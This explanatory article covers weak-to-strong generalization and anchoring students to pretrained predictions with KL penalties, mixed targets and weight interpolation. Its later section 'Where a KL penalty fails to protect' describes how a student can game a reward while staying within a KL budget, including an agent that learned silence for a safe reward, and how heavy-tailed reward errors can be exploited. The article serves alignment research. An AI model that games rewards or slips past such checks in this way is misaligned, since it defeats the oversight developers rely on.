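# Anchoring fine-tuned students to pretrained beliefs through KL penalties and weight interpolation

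## Background: weak labels, strong students and pretrained predictions

Anchoring a language model means keeping its predictions close to those it made before training on a new task. This matters most when the labels come from a source less capable than the model, because a model that fits those labels closely also learns the source's mistakes. Researchers call the less capable source the weak supervisor, its judgements weak labels, and the more capable model the strong student.

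In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had a small model teach a large one, with a future problem in mind. Developers steer chatbots largely by rewarding the replies that human evaluators rate highly, which works as long as the evaluators can tell a good reply from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they may not be able to, and the human becomes the weak supervisor. The experiment lets researchers study a version of that problem now and check the results against known answers.

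### A small model marks science answers

Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, paid crowd workers to write the 13,679 exam questions in SciQ, based on science textbooks. One question is what type of organism is used to make cheese and yogurt, and the options are mesophilic organisms (the correct answer), protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses. For weak-to-strong experiments, researchers pair each question with a single candidate answer and ask whether it is correct. They keep equal numbers of pairs with correct answers and incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%. Some incorrect answers are plausible, such as "respiratory sacs" for the little sacs at the ends of the bronchioles.

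In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to label such pairs for training Qwen-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. They first trained GPT-2 on correct labels for half of the data, after which it scored 64.7% on test questions. GPT-2 then labeled the other half, and Qwen-14B scored 77.9% after training on those labels. A second copy of Qwen-14B, trained on correct labels, scored 93.4%. The student therefore outperformed its weak supervisor but scored 15.5 points lower than the copy trained on correct labels.

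### What the student brings and what the labels ask of it

Qwen-14B already had knowledge from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and uses a far smaller labelled set, which in the SciQ experiment had at most 10,000 examples, each used twice. The usual explanation for why so little data is enough, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025), is that the model acquired most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning activates it. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation.

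A pretrained model can also attempt the task without fine-tuning. The prompt contains the question, the candidate answer and an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The prediction comes from comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two digits. This prediction is zero-shot because the model has had no training on the task and the prompt contains no worked examples.

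The pretrained prior covers both what the student predicts before any fine-tuning on the task and what it is disposed to learn once fine-tuning begins. A model may give a poor zero-shot answer because the prompt confuses it, yet still learn the right rule from a handful of labels. Burns and colleagues call a task "salient" to the student when, roughly, the student's internal representations already make the task easy to learn. An anchor is a narrower concept than the prior. It is a fixed model, or a fixed set of predictions, that the developer pulls the student toward during or after fine-tuning, and it is usually the student's own pretrained version. Below, f_0 is the anchor's prediction, f is the student's and f_w is the weak label.

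Weak labels come in two forms. If GPT-2 puts a probability of 0.7 on an answer being correct, the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is simply 1. Both Burns and colleagues and Lang and colleagues train students on soft labels in these true-or-false tasks. The training measures the student's distance from the label with cross-entropy, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) writes as L = −Σ p(i) log q(i), where p is the target distribution and q the model's. With two possible outcomes this becomes

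L = −[f_w ln f + (1 − f_w) ln(1 − f)].

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's prediction matches the weak label, whatever the correct answer is. Suppose the candidate answer is correct and the weak label is 0.7. A student that predicts 0.9 is closer to the truth than its supervisor, but its loss is 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a student that predicts 0.7. Even a student that predicts 0.5, giving equal probability to correct and incorrect, has a lower loss than the one at 0.9, at 0.69.

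Training on another model's soft labels predates the weak-to-strong problem. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) used this method to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one. It reported that adding a small term for the true labels to the objective helped, because the small model could not match its teacher exactly and erring toward the correct answer was useful. A strong student's objective has no such term because its developer lacks the true labels. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) defines the objective as that of ordinary fine-tuning, with the weak model's predictions in place of the ground truth.

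### Three models and one ratio

The SciQ experiment follows the design of Burns and colleagues, which needs three trained models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data. Its predictions on the other half become the weak labels.
2. The strong student is a large pretrained model fine-tuned on those weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. It stands for everything the large model could do on the task if the supervision were good.

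From the three test scores comes the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If a supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, although Xiao and Zhu define it with a minimum of zero.

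The results Lang and colleagues report for Qwen-14B under ordinary fine-tuning show how much the ratio depends on the task. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading.

| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
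| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

The two SciQ rows have almost the same PGR, but the students' accuracies differ by ten points. PGR measures how well a method uses a given supervisor and does not by itself show how good the resulting model is. It is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because one point of noise is then a large share of the gap.

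### What plain fine-tuning recovers

Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels as if the labels were true, a procedure they called naive fine-tuning. They ran it in 2023 on base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. In the hardest case, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%. Xiao and Zhu quote a much higher figure of 0.8 for the same tasks, which matches the result with an auxiliary confidence loss, an added term that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors. The weakest results came from reward modelling, where a model learns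 to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This was the most worrying result, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align chatbots.

Later work with open models reproduced the basic effect. Researchers at EleutherAI had a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a gap to recover. Naive fine-tuning still did poorly on harder tests in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built three test beds in chat preference, mathematics and code, and most of their baselines, including naive fine-tuning, had a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and reached 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97.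 The low figures for naive fine-tuning therefore show what happens when the developer does nothing about label errors, rather than a limit on what a student can recover from weak labels.

### Why a perfect fit scores zero

A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers on every new question would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. The training objective pushes the student toward this result, and a sufficiently flexible student would reach it with unlimited data and enough training. Any gain over the supervisor therefore comes from the student failing to imitate it on questions the supervisor gets wrong.

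Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as the questioner's own opinion. The student had only to copy it, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. In another experiment, they flipped correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern to copy, and students trained on these labels far outperformed them. These results suggest that the number of errors in the labels matters less than how easy the errors are to learn.

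Ordinary weak labels fall somewhere in between. On a true-or-false task, a student that shared none of its supervisor's errors could agree with the supervisor only when the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in synthetic experiments. A student that starts out well aligned with the true task soon beats its supervisor, but prolonged fine-tuning fits it to the supervisor's systematic errors. On chess puzzles, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than models of the same size with no training on the puzzles, so the weak labels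 did those students net harm.

The experiments of Burns and colleagues complicate the case for holding the student back, because larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Today's students may avoid copying weak supervisors' errors partly because small models make errors that are hard for large models to imitate. Human errors could be much easier to imitate, since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write. If so, restraining the student will matter more with human supervisors than present experiments suggest.

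### Four places to attach an anchor

The devices differ in what they hold still.

- An output anchor adds a penalty to the loss, of strength beta, that grows as the student's predictions move away from f_0.
- A target anchor changes the labels, training the student on (1 − lambda) f_w + lambda f_0 in place of f_w.
- A weight anchor averages the parameters of the base model and its fine-tuned version, number by number.
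- A capacity anchor limits how far the student can move at all, by training only a small classifier on frozen activations, by allowing only low-rank changes to the weights, or by stopping early.

The usual penalty on outputs is the KL divergence, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is zero when the two distributions match and depends on their order. With the anchor first, penalising outputs is equivalent to mixing targets. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss CE(f_w, f) + beta D_KL(f_0 ‖ f), where CE is the cross-entropy above with its target written first, has the same minimum as plain cross-entropy against the mixed label (f_w + beta f_0)/(1 + beta). A penalty of strength beta gives the anchor a weight of lambda = beta/(1 + beta). Suppose the weak label wrongly puts 0.7 on a false answer and the anchor puts 0.1 on it. The effective label is 0.4 when beta is 1, which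 corrects the mistake, but 0.58 when beta is 0.25, so the student still learns the wrong answer.

A strong anchor limits how much a student learns, even from good labels. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several strengths of a KL penalty toward the starting model while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on new facts from the news. At a strength of 0.1 the penalty made little difference, but from 0.3 upward the student learned substantially less than it did with no penalty. This kind of penalty discourages departures from the starting model whether the label is a supervisor's error or a fact the student lacked.

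### Is the anchor nearer the truth than the labels?

Whether to anchor at all depends on that question, and people disagree about it. When the anchor and the label disagree on a true-or-false item, one of them is right. Pulling the student toward the anchor helps if the anchor is right and hurts if the label is. When both make the same error, no mixture of the two can correct it. Replacing the labels entirely with the anchor's predictions therefore helps only if the anchor is more accurate than the labels. With partial anchoring, a less accurate anchor can still improve the labels if it is confident mainly where it is right.

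People who expect the anchor to be closer to the truth see weak-to-strong training as elicitation. In their view, the large model was trained on far more than its supervisor could teach it, so the labels need only indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. On many tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Sceptics reply that a pretrained model has learned what people write, which is not always true, and that anchoring could preserve a human simulator, a model that reports what a human would say instead of what it has inferred. EleutherAI warns more generally that a student repeatedly retrained on its own relabelled data might drift toward whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

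The evidence for anchoring so far varies by task. One method discovered by Wen and colleagues' AI agents relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of that study, the method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where Wen and colleagues note that the zero-shot predictions are much weaker. SciQ probably makes anchoring look more useful than it is. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that simple science questions of this kind had appeared in their models' pretraining text in some form, along with the answers. The pretraining text would not contain the answer to a question that no person has yet answered, so a good score on SciQ is only weak evidence that the student's prior would be worth keeping for such questions.

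## The view that anchoring is Bayesian updating on noisy labels

An anchor can be worth keeping even when it is less accurate than the weak labels. Suppose a supervisor answers 65% of true-or-false questions correctly and is equally accurate on every kind of question. The anchor answers 59% correctly. It is right half the time on four-fifths of the questions, but on the remaining fifth it assigns its answers a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. Following the anchor where it is confident and the supervisor everywhere else gives an accuracy of 71%, because 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71.

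A Bayesian reasoner would do the same, starting with a prior probability for a claim and revising it according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. On the Bayesian view of anchoring, the pretrained model supplies the prior and the weak labels are the evidence. The prior is useful if it carries information and its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct, even if it is right less often than the labels. If only half of the pretrained model's confident answers were right, the same policy would score 62%, and the developer would do better with the labels alone.

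### From a penalty to a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out the view for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure a reward model scores the student's texts, and training raises the average score while penalising the student for moving away from the pretrained model. The student f maximises

J(f) = E_f[r] − beta D_KL(f ‖ f_0),

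where r(x) is the reward for text x and E_f[r] is its average over texts drawn from the student. Four steps lead to the best possible f.

1. Writing out the divergence gives J(f) = Σ f(x) [r(x) − beta log(f(x)/f_0(x))].
2. Since r(x) equals beta log exp(r(x)/beta), the reward can move inside the logarithm: J(f) = −beta Σ f(x) log[f(x) / (f_0(x) exp(r(x)/beta))].
3. Let Z be the sum of f_0(x) exp(r(x)/beta) over all texts, and let f*(x) = f_0(x) exp(r(x)/beta)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The objective becomes J(f) = beta log Z − beta D_KL(f ‖ f*).
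4. The first term does not depend on the student. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only at f = f*, so f* is the maximum.

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a factor for the evidence and rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues make the match exact by reading the reward as a log probability. If r(x) is the log of the probability that text x is inoffensive, and beta is 1, then f* is the distribution of texts the pretrained model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Step 3 also shows that any other student falls short of the maximum by exactly beta times its divergence from f*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for agents that make a series of decisions, with the divergences summed over the series.

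Without the penalty, the best student puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The anchor therefore keeps probability spread across other texts, as well as limiting the effect of a faulty reward. As further support, Korbak and colleagues point to Generative Distributional Control, a method that fits the student to a target distribution without maximising any reward and gets comparable results. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the Bayesian view to alignment in general, as conditioning a pretrained prior on evidence about what people prefer.

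Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as beta. This is a serious gap for weak labels, because beta expresses how much the developer trusts the supervisor.

### Three ways to combine an anchor with a label

A weak label is a probability rather than a reward, and a developer can include it in the training objective in several ways. Each produces a different compromise between the label and the anchor.

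The first is ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty, CE(f_w, f) + beta D_KL(f_0 ‖ f). The KL term equals CE(f_0, f) minus the entropy of the anchor f_0, and that entropy does not depend on the student f. Minimizing this loss is therefore equivalent to training on the arithmetic mixture (f_w + beta f_0)/(1 + beta) as the label.

Putting the student first in both terms changes the answer. The loss D_KL(f ‖ f_w) + beta D_KL(f ‖ f_0) expands to Σ f [(1 + beta) log f − log f_w − beta log f_0]. By the same argument as in steps 3 and 4 above, its minimum is the geometric mixture:

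f ∝ f_w^(1/(1 + beta)) · f_0^(beta/(1 + beta)).

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives a weighted geometric mean of this kind by penalising a model for moving away from both its pretrained version and its version from the previous round. Statisticians faced the same choice between arithmetic and geometric means when they combined human experts' forecasts. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* traces the two averages to the asymmetry of the KL divergence.

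The third option is to use log f_w as the reward in the objective of Korbak and colleagues. The best student is then f ∝ f_0 · f_w^(1/beta). At beta = 1, this is the rescaled product of the two predictions, while the geometric mixture is the rescaled square root of that product. They differ because the mixture's objective uses D_KL(f ‖ f_w), which contains an extra term, Σ f log f, that favours an uncertain student.

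If the anchor gives a candidate answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and beta is 1, the arithmetic mixture is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60. The geometric mixture gives "correct" a weight of √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.520 and "incorrect" a weight of √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.265, which rescale to a probability of 0.66 for "correct". The product gives weights of 0.27 and 0.07, which rescale to 0.79. The three results differ more for some other pairs of probabilities.

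| Anchor f_0 | Weak label f_w | Arithmetic | Geometric | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

An anchor at 0.5 carries no information, so the product leaves the label unchanged, while both averages pull it toward 0.5. In the last row, moving the anchor from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the arithmetic mixture by only 0.05, so extreme confidence in the anchor has very little effect on that average.

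At beta = 1, all three rules nevertheless give the same answer to any true-or-false question, because each result is above 0.5 exactly when f_0 + f_w is above 1. They differ only in the confidence of the target they set. At other values of beta, they can give different answers. In the worked item, the arithmetic mixture switches to the supervisor's answer when beta drops below 0.5, and the other two switch below about 0.39.

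*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proves a limit on how far an arithmetic mixture can move from the reference distribution. If a share alpha of the mixture comes from the fine-tuned model's distribution, the mixture's KL divergence from the reference is at most alpha times the fine-tuned model's. In the worked item, the label is 1.03 nats from the anchor (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), so the even mixture can be at most 0.52 nats away. Its actual distance is 0.31 nats.

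### When the product is Bayes' rule

Of the three, only the product follows from Bayes' rule in the simplest model of a noisy label. Suppose the supervisor is calibrated on a set of questions where half of the candidate answers are correct. Of the candidates that receive a label of 0.3, 30% are correct, so a correct candidate is 3/7 as likely as an incorrect one to receive that label. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The anchor's odds are 9 to 1, so the posterior odds are 9 × 3/7 = 27/7, a probability of 27/34, or about 0.79.

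The same calculation can be done with counts. Among 1,000 candidates to which a calibrated anchor gives 0.9, 900 are correct and 100 are not. If the supervisor gives a label of 0.3 to 3% of correct candidates and 7% of incorrect ones, 27 correct candidates and 7 incorrect ones receive that label. This assumes that those percentages still hold among candidates the anchor rates at 0.9, which means the anchor's and supervisor's errors must be independent given whether a candidate is correct.

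The result also depends on the even base rate, which holds by design in the balanced true-or-false version of SciQ. In the original questions, only one option in four is correct. For a supervisor calibrated on these questions, a label of 0.3 is slight evidence for the candidate because it is above the base rate of 0.25. The likelihood ratio becomes (3/7)/(1/3) = 9/7, and the combined probability is 0.92.

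Independence is harder to ensure, since both models learned from similar text. If the supervisor only repeated the anchor, two predictions of 0.7 would contain no more information than one, yet the product rule would still combine them into 0.84. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend multiplying when people's opinions rest on private information and geometric averaging when they rest on shared information. A weak supervisor and a pretrained student probably fall between the two cases. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* likewise treats dependent evidence as a separate problem that needs its own weights.

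Dietrich and List are more critical of linear averaging, which they say can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the evidence. This is awkward for the Bayesian view, because ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty of the form D_KL(f_0 ‖ f) produces a linear average. Linear averaging does have one Bayesian reading. If exactly one of the two sources is reliable on each question, and nobody can tell which, then the right probability is the average of the two predictions, weighted by the chance that each source is the reliable one. But a small model and a large one seem more naturally described as two imperfect sources that are both informative.

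In the Bayesian reading, a beta above 1 in the rule f ∝ f_0 · f_w^(1/beta) discounts the labels of an overconfident supervisor. If the supervisor's log-odds are typically twice as large as they should be, beta should be 2, and the worked item comes out at 0.85. A developer with some correctly labelled questions could estimate beta by checking the supervisor's calibration, without training a series of students at different strengths.

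### A prior over answers and a prior over functions

EleutherAI interprets weak-to-strong training using a prior over functions, meaning whole rules for answering questions, instead of the separate probability for each answer used so far. On this interpretation, the supervisor's rough heuristics fit the labels better than the truth does, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. The student outperforms its supervisor as long as that prior outweighs the labels' evidence for the heuristics.

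Bissiri and Walker (2012) consider choosing a distribution over a model's parameters to minimize the expected log loss on the data plus the KL divergence from a prior distribution. The best choice is the Bayesian posterior, which weights each parameter setting in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. This is the result of Korbak and colleagues with beta set to 1 and the total log-likelihood as the reward, applied to parameter settings instead of texts.

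A prior over individual answers and a prior over combinations of answers can favour different answers, even when both come from the same model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. For the burger alone, mustard and "other" are each more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others. A penalty applied to one answer at a time ignores such connections between answers.

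The difference between a prior over answers and a prior over functions matters most for anchoring when the zero-shot predictions are poor. A student that misinterprets the prompt but learns quickly from labels has a bad prior over answers and a good prior over functions. Penalising changes to its outputs keeps it close to its bad answers and slows its learning from the labels. An output anchor therefore suits tasks where the pretrained model already answers well. Limiting how the weights can change comes closer to imposing a prior over functions, although the functions that are easy to learn under those limits may not be the true ones.

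More data also affects the two priors differently. Under an output penalty, each new question adds both a label and an anchor prediction, so the anchor's share stays at beta/(1 + beta) regardless of the number of questions. A prior over functions counts only once, so its relative influence shrinks as evidence from the labels accumulates.

### The pretrained model as the best available prior

Qiu and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of using the pretrained model as a prior over functions. Their learner assigns an answer to every question at once, and it has correct labels for N of the questions. It chooses the assignment π that maximises its accuracy on those labels minus the penalty

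√[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where P(π) is the prior probability of the whole assignment and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The quantity −log₂ P(π) is the number of bits needed to describe the assignment under the prior, so the learner prefers answers that are easy to describe.

Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this learner's accuracy. The bound is highest when the prior P minimizes the KL divergence D_KL(D ‖ P), where D is the distribution that generates the true answers. They then argue that a pretrained language model, trained on the largest sample available, is the best obtainable approximation to D.

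The theorem assumes that the N labels are correct, so as stated it does not cover weak supervision. It also assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length of the answers. If the answers take 1,000 bits to describe, δ must be far smaller than 1 in 2^1000, and the bound is informative only with well over 2,000 labels. With that many correct labels, a learner depends much less on its prior. The step from D to the pretrained model also treats a sample of what people write as a sample of the truth, which sceptics of anchoring deny.

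Qiu and colleagues note that showing a method maximises a lower bound is weaker than showing it is the best in practice, and that a method can be optimal in the worst case and still perform worse than others on typical problems. They did not compare their regulariser with others, including a KL penalty toward a reference model.

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments does bear on anchoring. A Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly re-answered 100 grade-school maths problems, using its own answers to the other problems as examples and no correct labels. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In preliminary runs, where each round drew only on the latest examples, results varied widely and the model sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. Drawing half of the samples from the model's starting condition made the runs steadier, and Qiu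 and colleagues liken this to KL regularisation. This sampling amounts to an arithmetic mixture with lambda at 0.5. The anchor helped here by limiting the model's own self-reinforcing errors rather than a supervisor's errors.

### With enough labels, a Bayesian student learns its supervisor

On the Bayesian view, if the student's hypotheses include "these labels are whatever the supervisor would output", the student will converge on that hypothesis given enough labels, because it is true. The student then predicts the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and its PGR is zero. The student therefore does better if its hypotheses leave out the process that produced the labels, although in ordinary statistics including that process is an advantage.

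The SciQ experiment allows a rough estimate of how quickly this could happen. GPT-2 labelled the questions with 64.7% accuracy. Suppose the labels are hard and the student assigns probability to two hypotheses. The first is that the labels are the truth with about 35% flipped at random, and the second is that they are GPT-2's answers, which the student can reproduce exactly. Each label then favours the second hypothesis by 0.94 bits on average. A prior of a million to one in favour of the truth amounts to 20 bits, so 22 labels are enough to outweigh it. To withstand 10,000 labels, the prior would have to favour the truth by more than 9,000 bits.

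GPT-2 has more than a hundred million parameters, and an exact description of it takes far more than 9,000 bits, so a student could reasonably assign more probability to the truth than to an exact copy of GPT-2 throughout such an experiment. The greater danger is a short rule that captures some of the supervisor's mistakes, such as a habit of marking longer answers correct. Such a rule takes so few bits to describe that, early in training, it already saves more bits on the labels than it adds. This would fit Burns and colleagues' finding that a student's true accuracy can peak and then fall within the first pass through the data.

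A student can have every hypothesis its supervisor has and still lack the imitation hypothesis. Suppose a supervisor is undecided between two rules and picks one at random to label each question. A student that considers each rule, but never a random alternation between them, cannot reproduce those labels. Perfect imitation may therefore require a student much stronger than its supervisor, just as a computer needs more power to emulate an old games console than the console itself had. If so, present experiments could look reassuring only because the students are not yet strong enough to imitate perfectly. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger students copying fewer errors, but those students may still have been far from the strength that perfect imitation requires.

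Discounting every label by the same factor only delays the point at which the labels outweigh the prior. With beta at 10, the prior in the example lasts for 213 labels instead of 22. To preserve the prior's influence indefinitely, the developer has to cap the combined weight of all the labels, for instance by giving the nth label a weight of 1/n², which adds up to about 1.6 labels' worth of evidence however long training goes on. The theory does not determine this cap, which represents how much the supervisor's labels are worth in total. By contrast, the penalty in Qiu et al. shrinks as 1/√N for an assignment of fixed description length, so a learner given weak labels instead of correct ones would eventually fit the weak labels.

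An output anchor avoids this problem because its share on each question is fixed. In the limit, a perfectly flexible student learns only the mixture of the two predictions. It can still beat its supervisor, as the 71% in the opening example shows, but a developer could get the same answers by running both models and combining their outputs. Any further gain has to come from how the student generalises, which a prior over answers does not describe. Experiments with mixed targets can test whether such a gain exists.

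### Where a KL penalty fails to protect

Even if the Bayesian account is right about what a KL penalty computes, the penalty may not keep the student close to anything a developer would trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a base model that imitates trusted people and a student that maximises a reward while staying near the base model. They first argue that the student can be close to the base model but far from the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the base model, being unsure, gives it a probability of 0.5%. A student that matches the base model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

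Their main theorem shows how far a capable student could exploit this. A Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out behaviour it has never seen, and it gives the most weight to behaviour that a short program can describe. For every hypothesis about how the people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising reward. No past data can separate the two, so the second keeps a share of the imitator's belief that depends only on how many extra bits it takes to write down. Once the event occurs, a student can follow the reward-maximising behaviour with a KL divergence bounded by the lengths of a few programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognises the event and one that specifies how much reward to aim for. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

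Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open base model. An agent played a teacher in a written dialogue and received a reward when the student character's replies had positive sentiment. They limited the agent to a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats from the base model over a 256-token episode. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, giving a safe reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

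Switching to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations produces a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a worried student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitated them. The experiment did not test the claim that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, and Mixtral is not strictly Bayesian. But the experiment does show that a small penalty per token can hide a large change in behaviour, and that it is better to limit the total over an episode.

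The proposed repair is a pessimistic anchor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people, a student that stays within a KL budget of this anchor is guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a language model. It would also limit how far the student could depart from human behaviour, even for good reasons.

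*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true usefulness plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme errors among the base model's outputs become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, a student can have arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the base model, yet produce outputs that are no more useful than the base model's.

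Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A student that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to its average reward and 0.15 nats to its KL divergence. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), either change would add at least about 10 nats, because such large errors are much rarer to begin with.

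By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty raises true usefulness without limit, provided that usefulness has no upper bound. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched one of the models for high-scoring token sequences but found none worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they think errors are not independent of usefulness in practice, and that this explains why optimizing hard against a reward model often makes outputs worse even when its tails are light.

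Neither result matters much for a student that marks single answers true or false. It has no third option to discover, and the reward log f_w can never exceed zero, so no answer can get an extremely high score. Both results become relevant when weak labels are used to train a reward model and a student then writes long texts to score highly under it. Reversing the KL divergence would not help in that case, because raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds 0.15 nats to D_KL(f ‖ f_0) but only 0.01 to D_KL(f_0 ‖ f), the form that produces the arithmetic mixture.

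## The view that the pretrained model already knows the answer

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a prior with weak labels, but no reason to expect the prior to be good. People who see weak-to-strong training as elicitation expect a good prior because they think the student can already do most of the task.

Burns and colleagues argue, using code as their example, that a model that can write a complicated program should also be able to tell whether the program does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to get the model to report that judgement, not teach it how to judge.

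The SciQ experiment is consistent with this view. Most of the questions test separate facts, and a label on a question about cheese gives no information about the lungs. Qwen-14B's gain over GPT-2 on questions outside the training set therefore almost certainly came from facts it had learned in pretraining.

Very few labels can also be enough to identify a task the student already represents. Suppose the student has many concepts, including "this answer is correct", and assigns each label about a 35% chance of being wrong. If the labels match that concept 65% of the time and an unrelated concept half the time, each label favours the correct concept by 0.13 bits on average, so about 75 labels favour it by a thousand to one. But if another concept matches 70% of the labels because it captures some of the supervisor's mistakes, about 220 labels favour that concept over the truth by the same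 margin. Elicitation therefore depends on the student having no existing concept that fits the weak labels better than the truth does.

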